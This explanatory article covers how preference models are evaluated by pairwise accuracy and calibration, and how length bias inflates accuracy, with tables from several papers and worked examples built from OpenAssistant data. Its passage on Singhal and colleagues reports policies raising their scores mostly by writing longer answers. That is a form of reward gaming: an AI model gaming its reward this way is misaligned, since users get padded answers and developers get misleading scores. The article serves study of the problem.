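# Preference-model accuracy and human judgement: why quality and length test sets can disagree

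## What does the pairwise accuracy of a preference model measure?

A preference model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of AI assistants train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, because almost anyone can make such a choice but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Once the model has learned from enough choices, a developer can use it to score millions of answers without asking anyone to judge them. Much of the research literature calls these models reward models, because the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant.

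Researchers usually evaluate a preference model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives a higher score to the answer that people picked.

### From human choices to a score

The data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a language model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two candidate answers. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one.

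Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together during training.

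The labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

To build the scorer, developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the last layer (the part that predicts the next word) and attach a layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million parameters to 70 billion. What links the numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

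$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer 1 scores 3.2 and answer 2 scores 2.0. The gap is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and the probability is 1/1.30, or about 0.77. Equal scores give exactly 0.5. Scores of −0.8 and −2.0 give 0.77 again, because only the gap enters the formula. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

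Training looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Writing $y_i^+$ for the chosen answer and $y_i^-$ for the rejected one, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.26 for a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 1.2, 0.69 for a tie, and 1.46 for a pair in which the chosen answer trails by 1.2. The gradient on the scores is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.23, 0.5 and 0.77 in those cases, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just correctly. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The loss has no term for truth, clarity or usefulness, so the model can lower it by using any property of the text that helps predict the labels.

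Developers then put the finished model to work on a policy, the language model whose answers they want to improve. In best-of-N sampling they draw N answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score; Bai and colleagues mostly drew 16. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both the Anthropic and the OpenAI team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training pushed up the average of

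$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the preference model overrates some kind of answer, training pushes the policy to produce more of it.

### What a hit or a miss leaves out

Pairwise accuracy takes a set of $n$ test pairs, ideally ones that the model did not see in training, and counts:

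$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)>r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the chosen answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get about 50%. Conventions differ slightly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts equal scores as misses and calls the result the win rate. The preference models of Ouyang and colleagues matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

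*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, also reports best-of-N accuracy, a stricter measure for prompts with several answers. It counts the model as correct only if the preferred answer outscores every alternative. If the preferred answer outscores two alternatives but loses to a third, pairwise accuracy for that prompt is 67% and best-of-N accuracy is zero.

Both counts ignore the size of the gap. A chosen answer counts as one miss whether it scores 0.01 or 20 below the rejected one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one trained on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". On RewardBench, a public test set, the ordinary model made 433 errors and the graded one made 282, or 35% fewer. The average gap in those errors fell much further, from 3.827 to 0.501. Under the Bradley-Terry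 formula, a gap of 3.827 amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Part of the difference in average gap may come from the scale of the scores, since the graded method learns its own cut-off points along the score axis and a penalty keeps them small. Accuracy alone would have shown only the drop in the number of errors.

The gap matters because the policy learns from the scores themselves. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that two preference models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. With $\beta=1$, a lead of 1.2 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 3.3. Doubling every score increases that factor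 to 11 but leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged.

Accuracy also doesn't show why a model chose one answer over the other. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six preference models on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with human preference labels. They tested each model with the real prompts, with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and with the prompts swapped at random. The model that scored best on the real prompts got 63.86% with those, 64.13% with the empty prompts and 64.40% with the swapped ones. Another model's accuracy rose from 56.25% with the real prompts to 61.41% with the swapped ones. Across all six models, the choice stayed the same in more than 85% of pairs, so their accuracy mostly did not come from how well the answer fit the question. Some bad answers are recognisably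 bad without their question, so the swap alone doesn't show that the models relied on length. However, for the two models whose scores the team plotted, the scores rose almost in a straight line with the length of the answer.

Testing a preference model on new pairs may not reveal that it has learned a shortcut if those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warned in *Loose lips sink ships*, an early study of the problem, that such a model can score almost perfectly on a held-out test set because the shortcut works there too.

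Pooled accuracy, the single figure for the whole test set, does not show which pairs the model missed. Accuracy can also be measured on test subsets, whose pairs share a stated property. For example, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, and marks out subsets of 5,195 pairs with hard prompts and 2,564 with mathematical prompts.

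Test sets can also be split by length. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in half the pairs, and two models both have a pooled accuracy of 70%. Model A gets 70% in each half, while model B gets 90% where the chosen answer is longer and 50% where it is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the difference between these two accuracies as its measure of length bias, which gives 0 points for A and 40 for B. The measure is crude, since the pairs in one half may be harder, but it shows a pattern that pooled accuracy does not. *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting biased preference models, uses a test subset built only from Arena pairs in which people had voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

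A subset built for another purpose may still contain length cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a tool that searches labelled text for shortcuts, found such cues in RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. In its "Focus" subset, which tests whether a model notices off-topic answers, length and formatting dominated the features that distinguished the rejected answers.

### Two meanings of calibration

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that people who test preference models use the word "calibration" in more than one sense. In the everyday sense, calibrating an instrument means checking its readings against a trusted standard. Pairwise accuracy is this kind of check, with the model's choices as the readings and human judgement as the standard. This sense matters when test sets for quality and for length disagree.

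In statistics, calibration has the narrower meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scores imply a 77% chance that people will prefer one answer in each of a thousand pairs, people should prefer that answer in about 770 of them. Bai and colleagues tested this by plotting accuracy against the score gap and comparing the curve with the one the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the predicted curve very well. Models also trained on harmfulness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied.

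A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. If 200 of 1,000 pairs fall in a bin with an average prediction of 77%, and the predictions come true for 140 of them (70%), the bin adds 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 to the error.

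The two checks can give different results. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a sensible probability of 77% into near-certainty. In practice, the two tend to move together. Thies and colleagues applied the probability check to RewardBench 2 and found a strong but imperfect correlation with the benchmark's overall score. The correlation was strongest in the subsets for focus and safety, and weakest in those for mathematics and following precise instructions.

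Well-calibrated probabilities do not rule out a length bias either. Suppose people picked the longer answer in 60% of the pairs in a test set. A model that ignores content and always scores the longer answer 0.41 higher would predict a 60% chance that people prefer it, so the model would be perfectly calibrated on that test set.

### Spurious features and length bias

A feature here is any measurable property of an answer, such as its word count, its number of bullet points or how confident it sounds. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious when, with the prompt and all the other listed features held fixed, the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it. Whether a feature such as length is spurious therefore depends on the particular collection of prompts and answers. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs, and a prompt that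 asks for fifty words makes length part of the task.

Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it similarly, as giving long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. A model whose scores rise with length on average does not necessarily have this bias.

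In an invented example, a prompt asks how many days a leap year has. One answer is "366. The extra day is 29 February." The other praises the question, spends three paragraphs on the history of the calendar and the Earth's orbit, and concludes that a leap year has 365 days. People choose the short answer. A preference model that scores the short answer 1.4 and the long one 2.6 gives the short answer a 23% chance of being preferred, so the pair counts as one miss.

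Bai and colleagues report a real case that looks similar. The question was how US presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of not knowing and a suggestion to search the web. The other explained the Electoral College at length but got the numbers wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Their preference models strongly favoured the long answer. Researchers had written the long answer, so it was probably unlike anything in the training data, and it was also more fluent and apparently more helpful. One pair is not enough to tell whether length, fluency or apparent helpfulness caused the error.

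Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, erred in the opposite direction and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

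## How can a good accuracy hide a failure to judge quality?

The older model in that experiment would do well on any test set in which the better answer is usually also the longer one. Its accuracy would depend on how often the better answer is longer, and on what the model does in the other pairs.

Of $n$ test pairs, let $p$ be the share in which the chosen answer is longer, leaving aside the few pairs of equal length. Say the model ranks a fraction $a_L$ of these pairs correctly, and a fraction $a_S$ of the pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. It then gets $a_L\,pn$ pairs right in the first group and $a_S\,(1-p)n$ in the second. Adding the two and dividing by $n$ gives the pooled accuracy:

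$$A = p\,a_L + (1-p)\,a_S$$

A scorer that always picks the longer answer gets every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second group wrong, so $a_L=1$, $a_S=0$ and $A=p$. On a test set with $p=0.6$, it scores 60% using length alone, which makes it a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing. If another model also scores 60% on that set, its accuracy doesn't show whether it only compares lengths or ignores length and judges the content correctly in 60% of pairs.

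Training tends to widen the gap in accuracy between pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Suppose a model that judges by content is right 90% of the time in half the pairs, where the content is clear to it, and 55% of the time in the other half. If it always relies on content, its accuracy is 72.5% in both groups. If it instead picks the longer answer in the unclear pairs, and people preferred the longer answer in 60% of all pairs ($p=0.6$), its accuracy is 95% when they preferred the longer answer and 45% when they preferred the shorter one. Its overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points to 75%, even though it now does worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer. The training loss uses probabilities instead of counting correct choices, but it also rewards favouring the longer answer when the content is unclear.

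### Accuracy by length difference

Cai and colleagues took their test pairs from the first turn of English conversations in OpenAssistant, where people had ranked several answers to each prompt. They used the top-ranked answer as the chosen one and the second as the rejected one. The chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of the pairs, so a scorer that always picked the longer answer would reach that accuracy.

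The six baseline models are ordinary preference models with no correction for length. They come from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored between 56.25% and 63.86%, and three of them did worse than the length-only scorer. The best beat it by four points, but the test set has only 368 pairs (every accuracy the team reports for these models is a multiple of 1/368), so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

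The team then broke down the accuracy of three of the models by the difference in length between the two answers. Lengths are probably in words, the unit the paper uses for its length limits. The pair counts in the second column are reconstructed from the percentages.

| Chosen length minus rejected length | Pairs (reconstructed) | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 or below | 33 | 9.10% | 18.19% | 18.19% |
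| −100 to −50 | 33 | 6.06% | 15.16% | 9.10% |
| −50 to 0 | 77 | 38.96% | 29.87% | 40.26% |
| 0 to 50 | 109 | 84.40% | 81.65% | 67.89% |
| 50 to 100 | 49 | 89.79% | 91.84% | 79.59% |
| 100 or above | 67 | 95.52% | 88.46% | 88.06% |

The small Qwen model matched people's choice about 9% of the time when they preferred a much shorter answer to its rival, and 95% of the time when they preferred a much longer one.

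The reconstruction works because few fractions produce these percentages. For example, 6.06% is 2 out of 33, 38.96% is 30 out of 77 and 84.40% is 92 out of 109. The six group sizes that fit add up to 368, which matches the total implied by the pooled accuracies. On these counts, the small Qwen model was right in 35 of the 143 pairs whose chosen answer was shorter (24%) and in 200 of the other 225 (89%), for a total of 235 out of 368 (63.86%). The Llama model was right in 40 of the 143 (28%) and 172 of the 225 (76%).

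The figures don't fully match, but none of the mismatches comes close to explaining a gap between 24% and 89%. A share of 59.78% means the chosen answer is longer in 220 pairs, so about five of the 225 pairs must have answers of equal length. The paper reports 63.86% for the basic version of the small Qwen model and 62.77% for the instruction-tuned version, but it labels the split by length with the instruction-tuned version's name. For the larger Qwen model, 88.46% does not correspond to any whole number of pairs out of 67, so the totals above leave that model out.

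An accuracy of 9% on the pairs with a shorter chosen answer means that the model systematically scores the wrong answer higher, unless nearly all the labels in that group are wrong. Harder pairs or careless labelling would only pull the accuracy down towards 50%.

By the same counts, the small Qwen model usually picked the longer answer, even when people preferred the shorter one. In the 100 pairs where the answers differed in length by 100 or more, people preferred the longer answer 67 times and the model 94 times. Over the whole test set, the model picked the longer answer in about 84% of pairs, against about 60% for people. It picked the shorter answer in roughly 60 pairs and was right in 35 of them and wrong in 25. Reading the content therefore gave it a net gain of only about ten correct pairs out of 368 over always picking the longer answer.

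A model optimized only for accuracy would prefer the much longer answer about 94% of the time, even though people prefer it only 67% of the time. If length were the only information available, the model would be most accurate if it picked the longer answer every time. The gap between the two figures is less telling than how rarely anything else in the text outweighed the difference in length in the model's choices.

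### Taking the prompt away

As controls, Cai and colleagues gave all six models blank and shuffled prompts. The last two columns of the table show the share of pairs in which each model picked the same answer as with the real prompt.

| Model | Real prompt | Blank | Shuffled | Same choice, blank | Same choice, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, basic | 63.86% | 64.13% | 64.40% | 89.40% | 87.34% |
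| Qwen2-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 62.77% | 65.22% | 60.87% | 92.12% | 90.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, basic | 57.07% | 60.05% | 60.33% | 88.32% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 63.04% | 62.23% | 60.60% | 88.60% | 89.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, basic | 56.25% | 60.05% | 61.41% | 89.40% | 85.24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 57.88% | 58.15% | 56.25% | 88.59% | 87.26% |

The models' average accuracy was 60.1% with the real prompts, 61.6% with blank ones and 60.6% with shuffled ones. Blanking the prompt changed 29 choices by the instruction-tuned version of the small Qwen model, 19 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. On this test set, the prompt hardly affected the models' choices, and when it did, it helped about as often as it hurt.

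Blanking the prompt leaves the answer's fluency, layout, apparent confidence and any refusal to help in place, so none of this singles out length. The answer often reveals most of the question too. For example, an answer about the number of days in a leap year makes it fairly clear what somebody asked.

There is also direct evidence that these models used more than length. A scorer that used only length would make the same choice in every pair after any change to the prompt, and it would get every pair with a shorter chosen answer wrong. The small Qwen model got 24% of those pairs right, and 39% where the difference in length was under 50. It is harder to say what else the model used. Lamparth and colleagues stress that surface features such as length and confidence occur together and are partly informative about quality, so a score that rises with length may reflect something else that long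 answers tend to have.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to isolate the length cue. They trained a main preference model alongside a second one, which they called the bias-only expert, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They intended the bias-only expert to learn the length cue so that the main model would not have to, and they added random noise to its input to keep it from learning anything subtler. When each model had 7.1 billion parameters, the main model reached 67.5% accuracy on the test pairs and the bias-only expert reached 66.7%.

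The experiment shows that a model intended to learn only the shortcut can match the accuracy of one intended to learn everything. It doesn't show that the shortcut was length, or that crude cues account for almost all of the accuracy. The bias-only expert's accuracy rose steadily with its size, from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, and counting words doesn't require a model that large. Much of the meaning probably got through the noise.

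*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) suggests that length alone is a weak cue in the same Anthropic data. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as preference models, first on the text alone and then with four extra measurements: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how close it was in meaning to the prompt. With text alone, no model scored above 0.74 on the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the measurements added, the best model reached 0.84. Each measurement had little effect by itself, and the gain depended partly on how they combined.

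The cleanest test of whether length itself affects the score is to change an answer's length while keeping its meaning. Cai and colleagues did this on a small scale by having a language model rewrite each chosen answer at three lengths. Their baseline models' scores rose from the shortest version to the longest. The team also rebuilt the whole test set with rewritten answers so that length would no longer predict the label.

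### Balancing the training data

Another test is to remove the length cue from the training data and measure how much accuracy remains. In the best-known attempt, *A Long Way to Go* (October 2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained preference models on top of Llama-7B, a model now several generations old, using three data sets with very different labels. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack has pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model writes both answers and is told to make one worse, so the labels come from the instructions and not from a reader.

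The team first measured the accuracy of the length-only scorer, which it called length heuristic agreement. All three data sets leaned slightly towards longer answers. The team then balanced the pairs so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, ordinary | Length correlation, balanced |
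|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The correlation is between an answer's score and its length, on a scale from −1 to 1. On WebGPT, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.5 points above chance, and the balanced model's was 2.6 points above. Taken at face value, this means that more than three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy above chance came from length.

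The true share is probably smaller, because if balancing means discarding surplus pairs, the balanced model also had less data to learn from. Adding artificial pairs to the training data worked much better in the same study, cutting the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 while accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. So those answers contained something to learn besides length, and the ordinary model had reached its accuracy without learning it. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by seven points but barely changed the correlation, so an even split of longer and shorter chosen answers doesn't guarantee that a model's scores won't depend on length.

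Singhal and colleagues found what the 61.5% accuracy had hidden when they used the scores to train a policy. The policy's answers scored higher after training, as they should. The team then sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the scores had improved within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from better scores at the same length, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The same-length share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting policy already wrote close to the length limit and could not make its answers much longer.

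### Two subsets in place of one score

By 2026 some researchers were reporting the two terms of the decomposition separately. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the OpenAssistant experiments, split about 5,000 test pairs from Anthropic's data into those whose chosen answer was longer (58%) and those whose rejected answer was longer. The paper introduces FiMi-RM, which starts from an ordinary preference model and trains a small second network to predict that model's scores from answer length alone. Training of the preference model then resumes with an added penalty whenever its scores correlate with those predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so that the small one continues to fit whatever length pattern remains.

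The researchers compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary model and two older remedies, a length penalty and ODIN. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each unit of length. ODIN gives the model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Model and test pairs | Ordinary | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all pairs | 70.14% | 70.45% | 70.08% | 69.75% |
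| Qwen2.5-7B, chosen longer | 80.72% | 79.76% | 78.61% | 73.60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejected longer | 56.88% | 59.01% | 59.50% | 65.70% |
| Gemma2-9B, all pairs | 66.42% | 67.31% | 67.81% | 67.34% |
| Gemma2-9B, chosen longer | 80.86% | 79.41% | 76.81% | 69.07% |
| Gemma2-9B, rejected longer | 47.63% | 51.81% | 56.69% | 66.38% |

The four Qwen models differ by less than a point in pooled accuracy, and FiMi-RM ranks last. But the gap between accuracy on the two subsets is 24 points for the ordinary model and 8 for FiMi-RM. With Google's Gemma, the gap is 33 points for the ordinary model and under 3 for FiMi-RM, and the ordinary model does slightly worse than chance when the rejected answer is longer.

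(Weighting the subsets by 58% and 42% gives totals about half a point above the reported ones. Pairs of equal length, which belong to neither subset, may account for that.)

FiMi-RM loses 7 points on the larger of the two Qwen subsets and gains 9 on the other. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss doesn't reflect worse judgement, because part of the ordinary model's 80.72% came from following length. They support this with a best-of-N test in which each preference model picked the best of eight answers and GPT-4 compared the picks with the starting policy's own answers. After a correction for GPT-4's preference for longer answers, FiMi-RM's picks won 72.6% of the time with Qwen, against 68.3% for the ordinary model's, and 66.7% against 62.9% with Gemma. This evidence is indirect because the judge was a language model, but both results favour FiMi-RM.

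The small network also showed that the score rose almost linearly with length for answers of up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases dipped. The same model could therefore have a much smaller gap on a test set of long answers than on one of short answers.

It is harder than it looks from the table to say how small the gap should be. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preference is entirely independent of length, since people often like detail and sometimes ask for it. If longer answers are more often better, a model that judges imperfectly will make fewer mistakes by slightly favouring them, so some gap will remain.

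If the labels favour longer answers for no good reason, the gap should be reversed, with a good judge of quality scoring higher on the pairs where people chose the shorter answer. Suppose the longer answer is better in exactly half the pairs, and people spot the better answer 85% of the time when it is longer but only 65% of the time when it is shorter. They then choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, about the same share as in OpenAssistant. A perfect judge of quality would agree with them in 71% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 81% of those where they chose the shorter one. On that test set, a model with equal accuracy on both subsets would still favour long answers.

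## How are separate test sets for quality and for length built?

When Zhao and colleagues split their test pairs by which answer was longer, the two subsets contained different questions, so one subset may have been harder. The split also can't show what a model does when the user asks for a particular length. Cai and colleagues dealt with both problems by rewriting answers. For the quality set, they made two pairs for each prompt, one in which the better answer is shorter and one in which it is longer. For the length set, they took a short and a long version of the same good answer and added to the prompt a word limit that only one version meets.

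### The source pairs

The team held out 10% of the OpenAssistant comparisons for testing, which gave the 368 pairs that lean towards longer answers. They used 70% of the remaining data to train the preference models and the other 30% to teach the basic versions of the language models to answer prompts. By that arithmetic, each baseline preference model was trained on about 2,300 comparisons, compared with 30,000 in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

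Suppose a held-out prompt is "Should I keep bread in the fridge?" and people ranked a correct 22-word answer first and a wrong 37-word answer second. The table shows both invented answers and the four rewrites that the procedure needs.

| Version | Words | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, original | 22 | No. Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because cold hardens its starch. Keep it in a bread bin, or freeze it. |
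| Chosen, first rewrite | 16 | No. Cold hardens the starch, so bread goes stale faster. Use a bread bin or freezer. |
| Chosen, second rewrite | 40 | No, the fridge is a poor place for bread. Its starch hardens faster in the cold, so the loaf goes stale sooner. Keep the loaf in a bread bin, or freeze it if you want to store it for longer. |
| Rejected, original | 37 | Yes. The fridge is the best place for bread, because the cold keeps it soft and stops it from going stale. Bread left in a bread bin dries out and will be hard in a few days. |
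| Rejected, expanded | 50 | Yes. The fridge is the best place for bread, because the cold keeps every slice soft and stops the loaf from going stale. Bread left in a bread bin loses its moisture to the warm kitchen air, so it dries out and will be hard in just a few days. |
| Rejected, compressed | 12 | Yes. The fridge keeps bread soft, but bread bins dry it out. |

### The quality set

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does all the rewriting. It first receives the prompt and the chosen answer, with an instruction to write a longer or shorter answer that has a similar meaning. The team does this twice for each chosen answer. In the example, the two new answers have 16 and 40 words.

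The rejected answer's length needs tighter control, because each new version has to be longer or shorter than a particular version of the chosen answer. GPT-4o is unreliable at hitting a requested length, so the team doesn't ask it for a number of words. They use one prompt to have it expand the answer with relevant details and another to have it shorten the answer while keeping the core meaning. A program then checks that the expanded rejected answer is longer than the first rewrite of the chosen answer (50 words against 16), and that the compressed rejected answer is shorter than the second rewrite (12 words against 40).

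The bread prompt therefore yields two test pairs. In one, the correct answer has 16 words and the wrong one has 50. In the other, the correct answer has 40 words and the wrong one has 12.

Every rewrite also has to pass a content check. GPT-4o compares the original answer and the rewrite, given the prompt, and judges which is better or whether they are equal. Cai and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the two mean the same, but the grading prompt covers only how well each answer follows the instruction and how good its content is. A rewrite that advised against the fridge because bread picks up the smell of other food could pass as equally good, even though it gives a different reason. This matters little for the quality set, which depends only on which answer is better, but more for the length set, which depends on the two answers having the same meaning.

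At no point in this procedure does GPT-4o compare a rewritten correct answer with a rewritten wrong one. The label follows from three other comparisons. People preferred the original chosen answer to the original rejected one, and GPT-4o rated each of the two rewrites as equal to its own original. The team set things up this way because GPT-4o itself tends to favour long answers, and they didn't want to rely on its output unchecked. The bias can still get in through the check, since a longer rewrite that has become slightly worse may pass as equal. (The team also asked volunteers to judge a sample of the finished pairs.)

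The length-only scorer prefers the 50-word wrong answer in the first bread pair and the 40-word correct answer in the second, so it gets one of the two right. Because each prompt contributes one pair of each kind, the share of pairs with a longer chosen answer is exactly one half, and the formula for pooled accuracy becomes

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_S$$

The length-only scorer, with $a_L=1$ and $a_S=0$, gets 50%, down from 59.78% on the source pairs. A scorer that always picks the shorter answer also gets 50%. If the small Qwen model kept its two rates from the source pairs (89% and 24%), its accuracy would drop from 64% to about 57%.

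Length can still decide a model's choice on the quality set, but a consistent preference for longer answers no longer raises the total and can lower it. A model that would reject the wrong bread advice if both answers were the same length may still pick the 50-word version because it is longer, and so get the pair wrong. Low accuracy on the quality set can therefore come from poor judgement or from a length bias that overrides good judgement. Comparing $a_L$ with $a_S$ would help to tell these apart. The comparison is cleaner than on ordinary test data because both halves of the quality set cover the same questions with the same right and wrong content. Cai and colleagues report only the combined figure.

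The guarantee of 50% applies to scorers that always favour longer answers or always favour shorter ones. A scorer that favours a particular length can do better. For example, one that picks whichever answer is closer to 30 words gets both bread pairs right using length alone. In the first pair, the correct answer is 14 words away from that target and the wrong one is 20 away. In the second, the correct answer is 10 words away and the wrong one is 18 away. This can happen because the procedure produces both longer and shorter versions of the rejected answer, which may leave the chosen versions in the middle. A preference for medium length is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found scores that levelled off or dipped for long answers.

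The reported percentages indicate roughly how many pairs the quality set contains. All 368 prompts would give 736 pairs, two per prompt. In the main comparison, most of the baseline models' accuracies fit 376 pairs (54.26% is 204 out of 376, for example), and most accuracies for the models trained with the team's own correction fit 312. About half of the possible pairs or more must therefore have been dropped, presumably because the rewrites failed a check. The two groups of models may also have been tested on slightly different versions of the set. With so few pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points, assuming the two pairs from each prompt are independent.

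### The length set

The word limits use the wording from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which puts a single sentence before the original prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 25 words or less." Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues argue that many prompts don't make clear how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for a few sentences or several pages, and people who compare two answers have to guess which the user wanted unless the prompt states a limit.

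A program can check such a limit without judging content, but it needs a definition of a word. Yuan and colleagues split the text with a standard language-processing library and leave out punctuation marks. The library separates contractions, so "I'd" counts as two words, and a sentence most people would count as 11 words can come out as 12.

Yuan and colleagues designed the length limits for a training method called length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). The method takes ordinary preference pairs, drops those whose answers differ in length by fewer than 10 words, and makes two new pairs from each remaining pair. The first new pair has a limit 10 words above the longer answer's length, so both answers are within it and the label stays the same. The second has a limit drawn at random between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer is within it and that answer becomes the chosen one.

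For the original bread answers, which have 22 and 37 words, the first limit would be 47 words and the second might be 30. The shorter answer is correct, so it is the chosen answer under both limits. If the shorter answer had been wrong, the 30-word limit would have reversed the label and made it the chosen answer.

Such reversals are common. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 comparisons, also from OpenAssistant. After they dropped 223 with answers of similar length, the chosen answer was longer in 1,894 and shorter in 1,083. Their rule reverses the label in all 1,894, nearly a third of the 5,954 new pairs. (Their appendix gives the number of reversals as 1,083, apparently a slip.) They accept the reversals because they treat the length limit as a hard constraint that an answer must meet before its quality counts.

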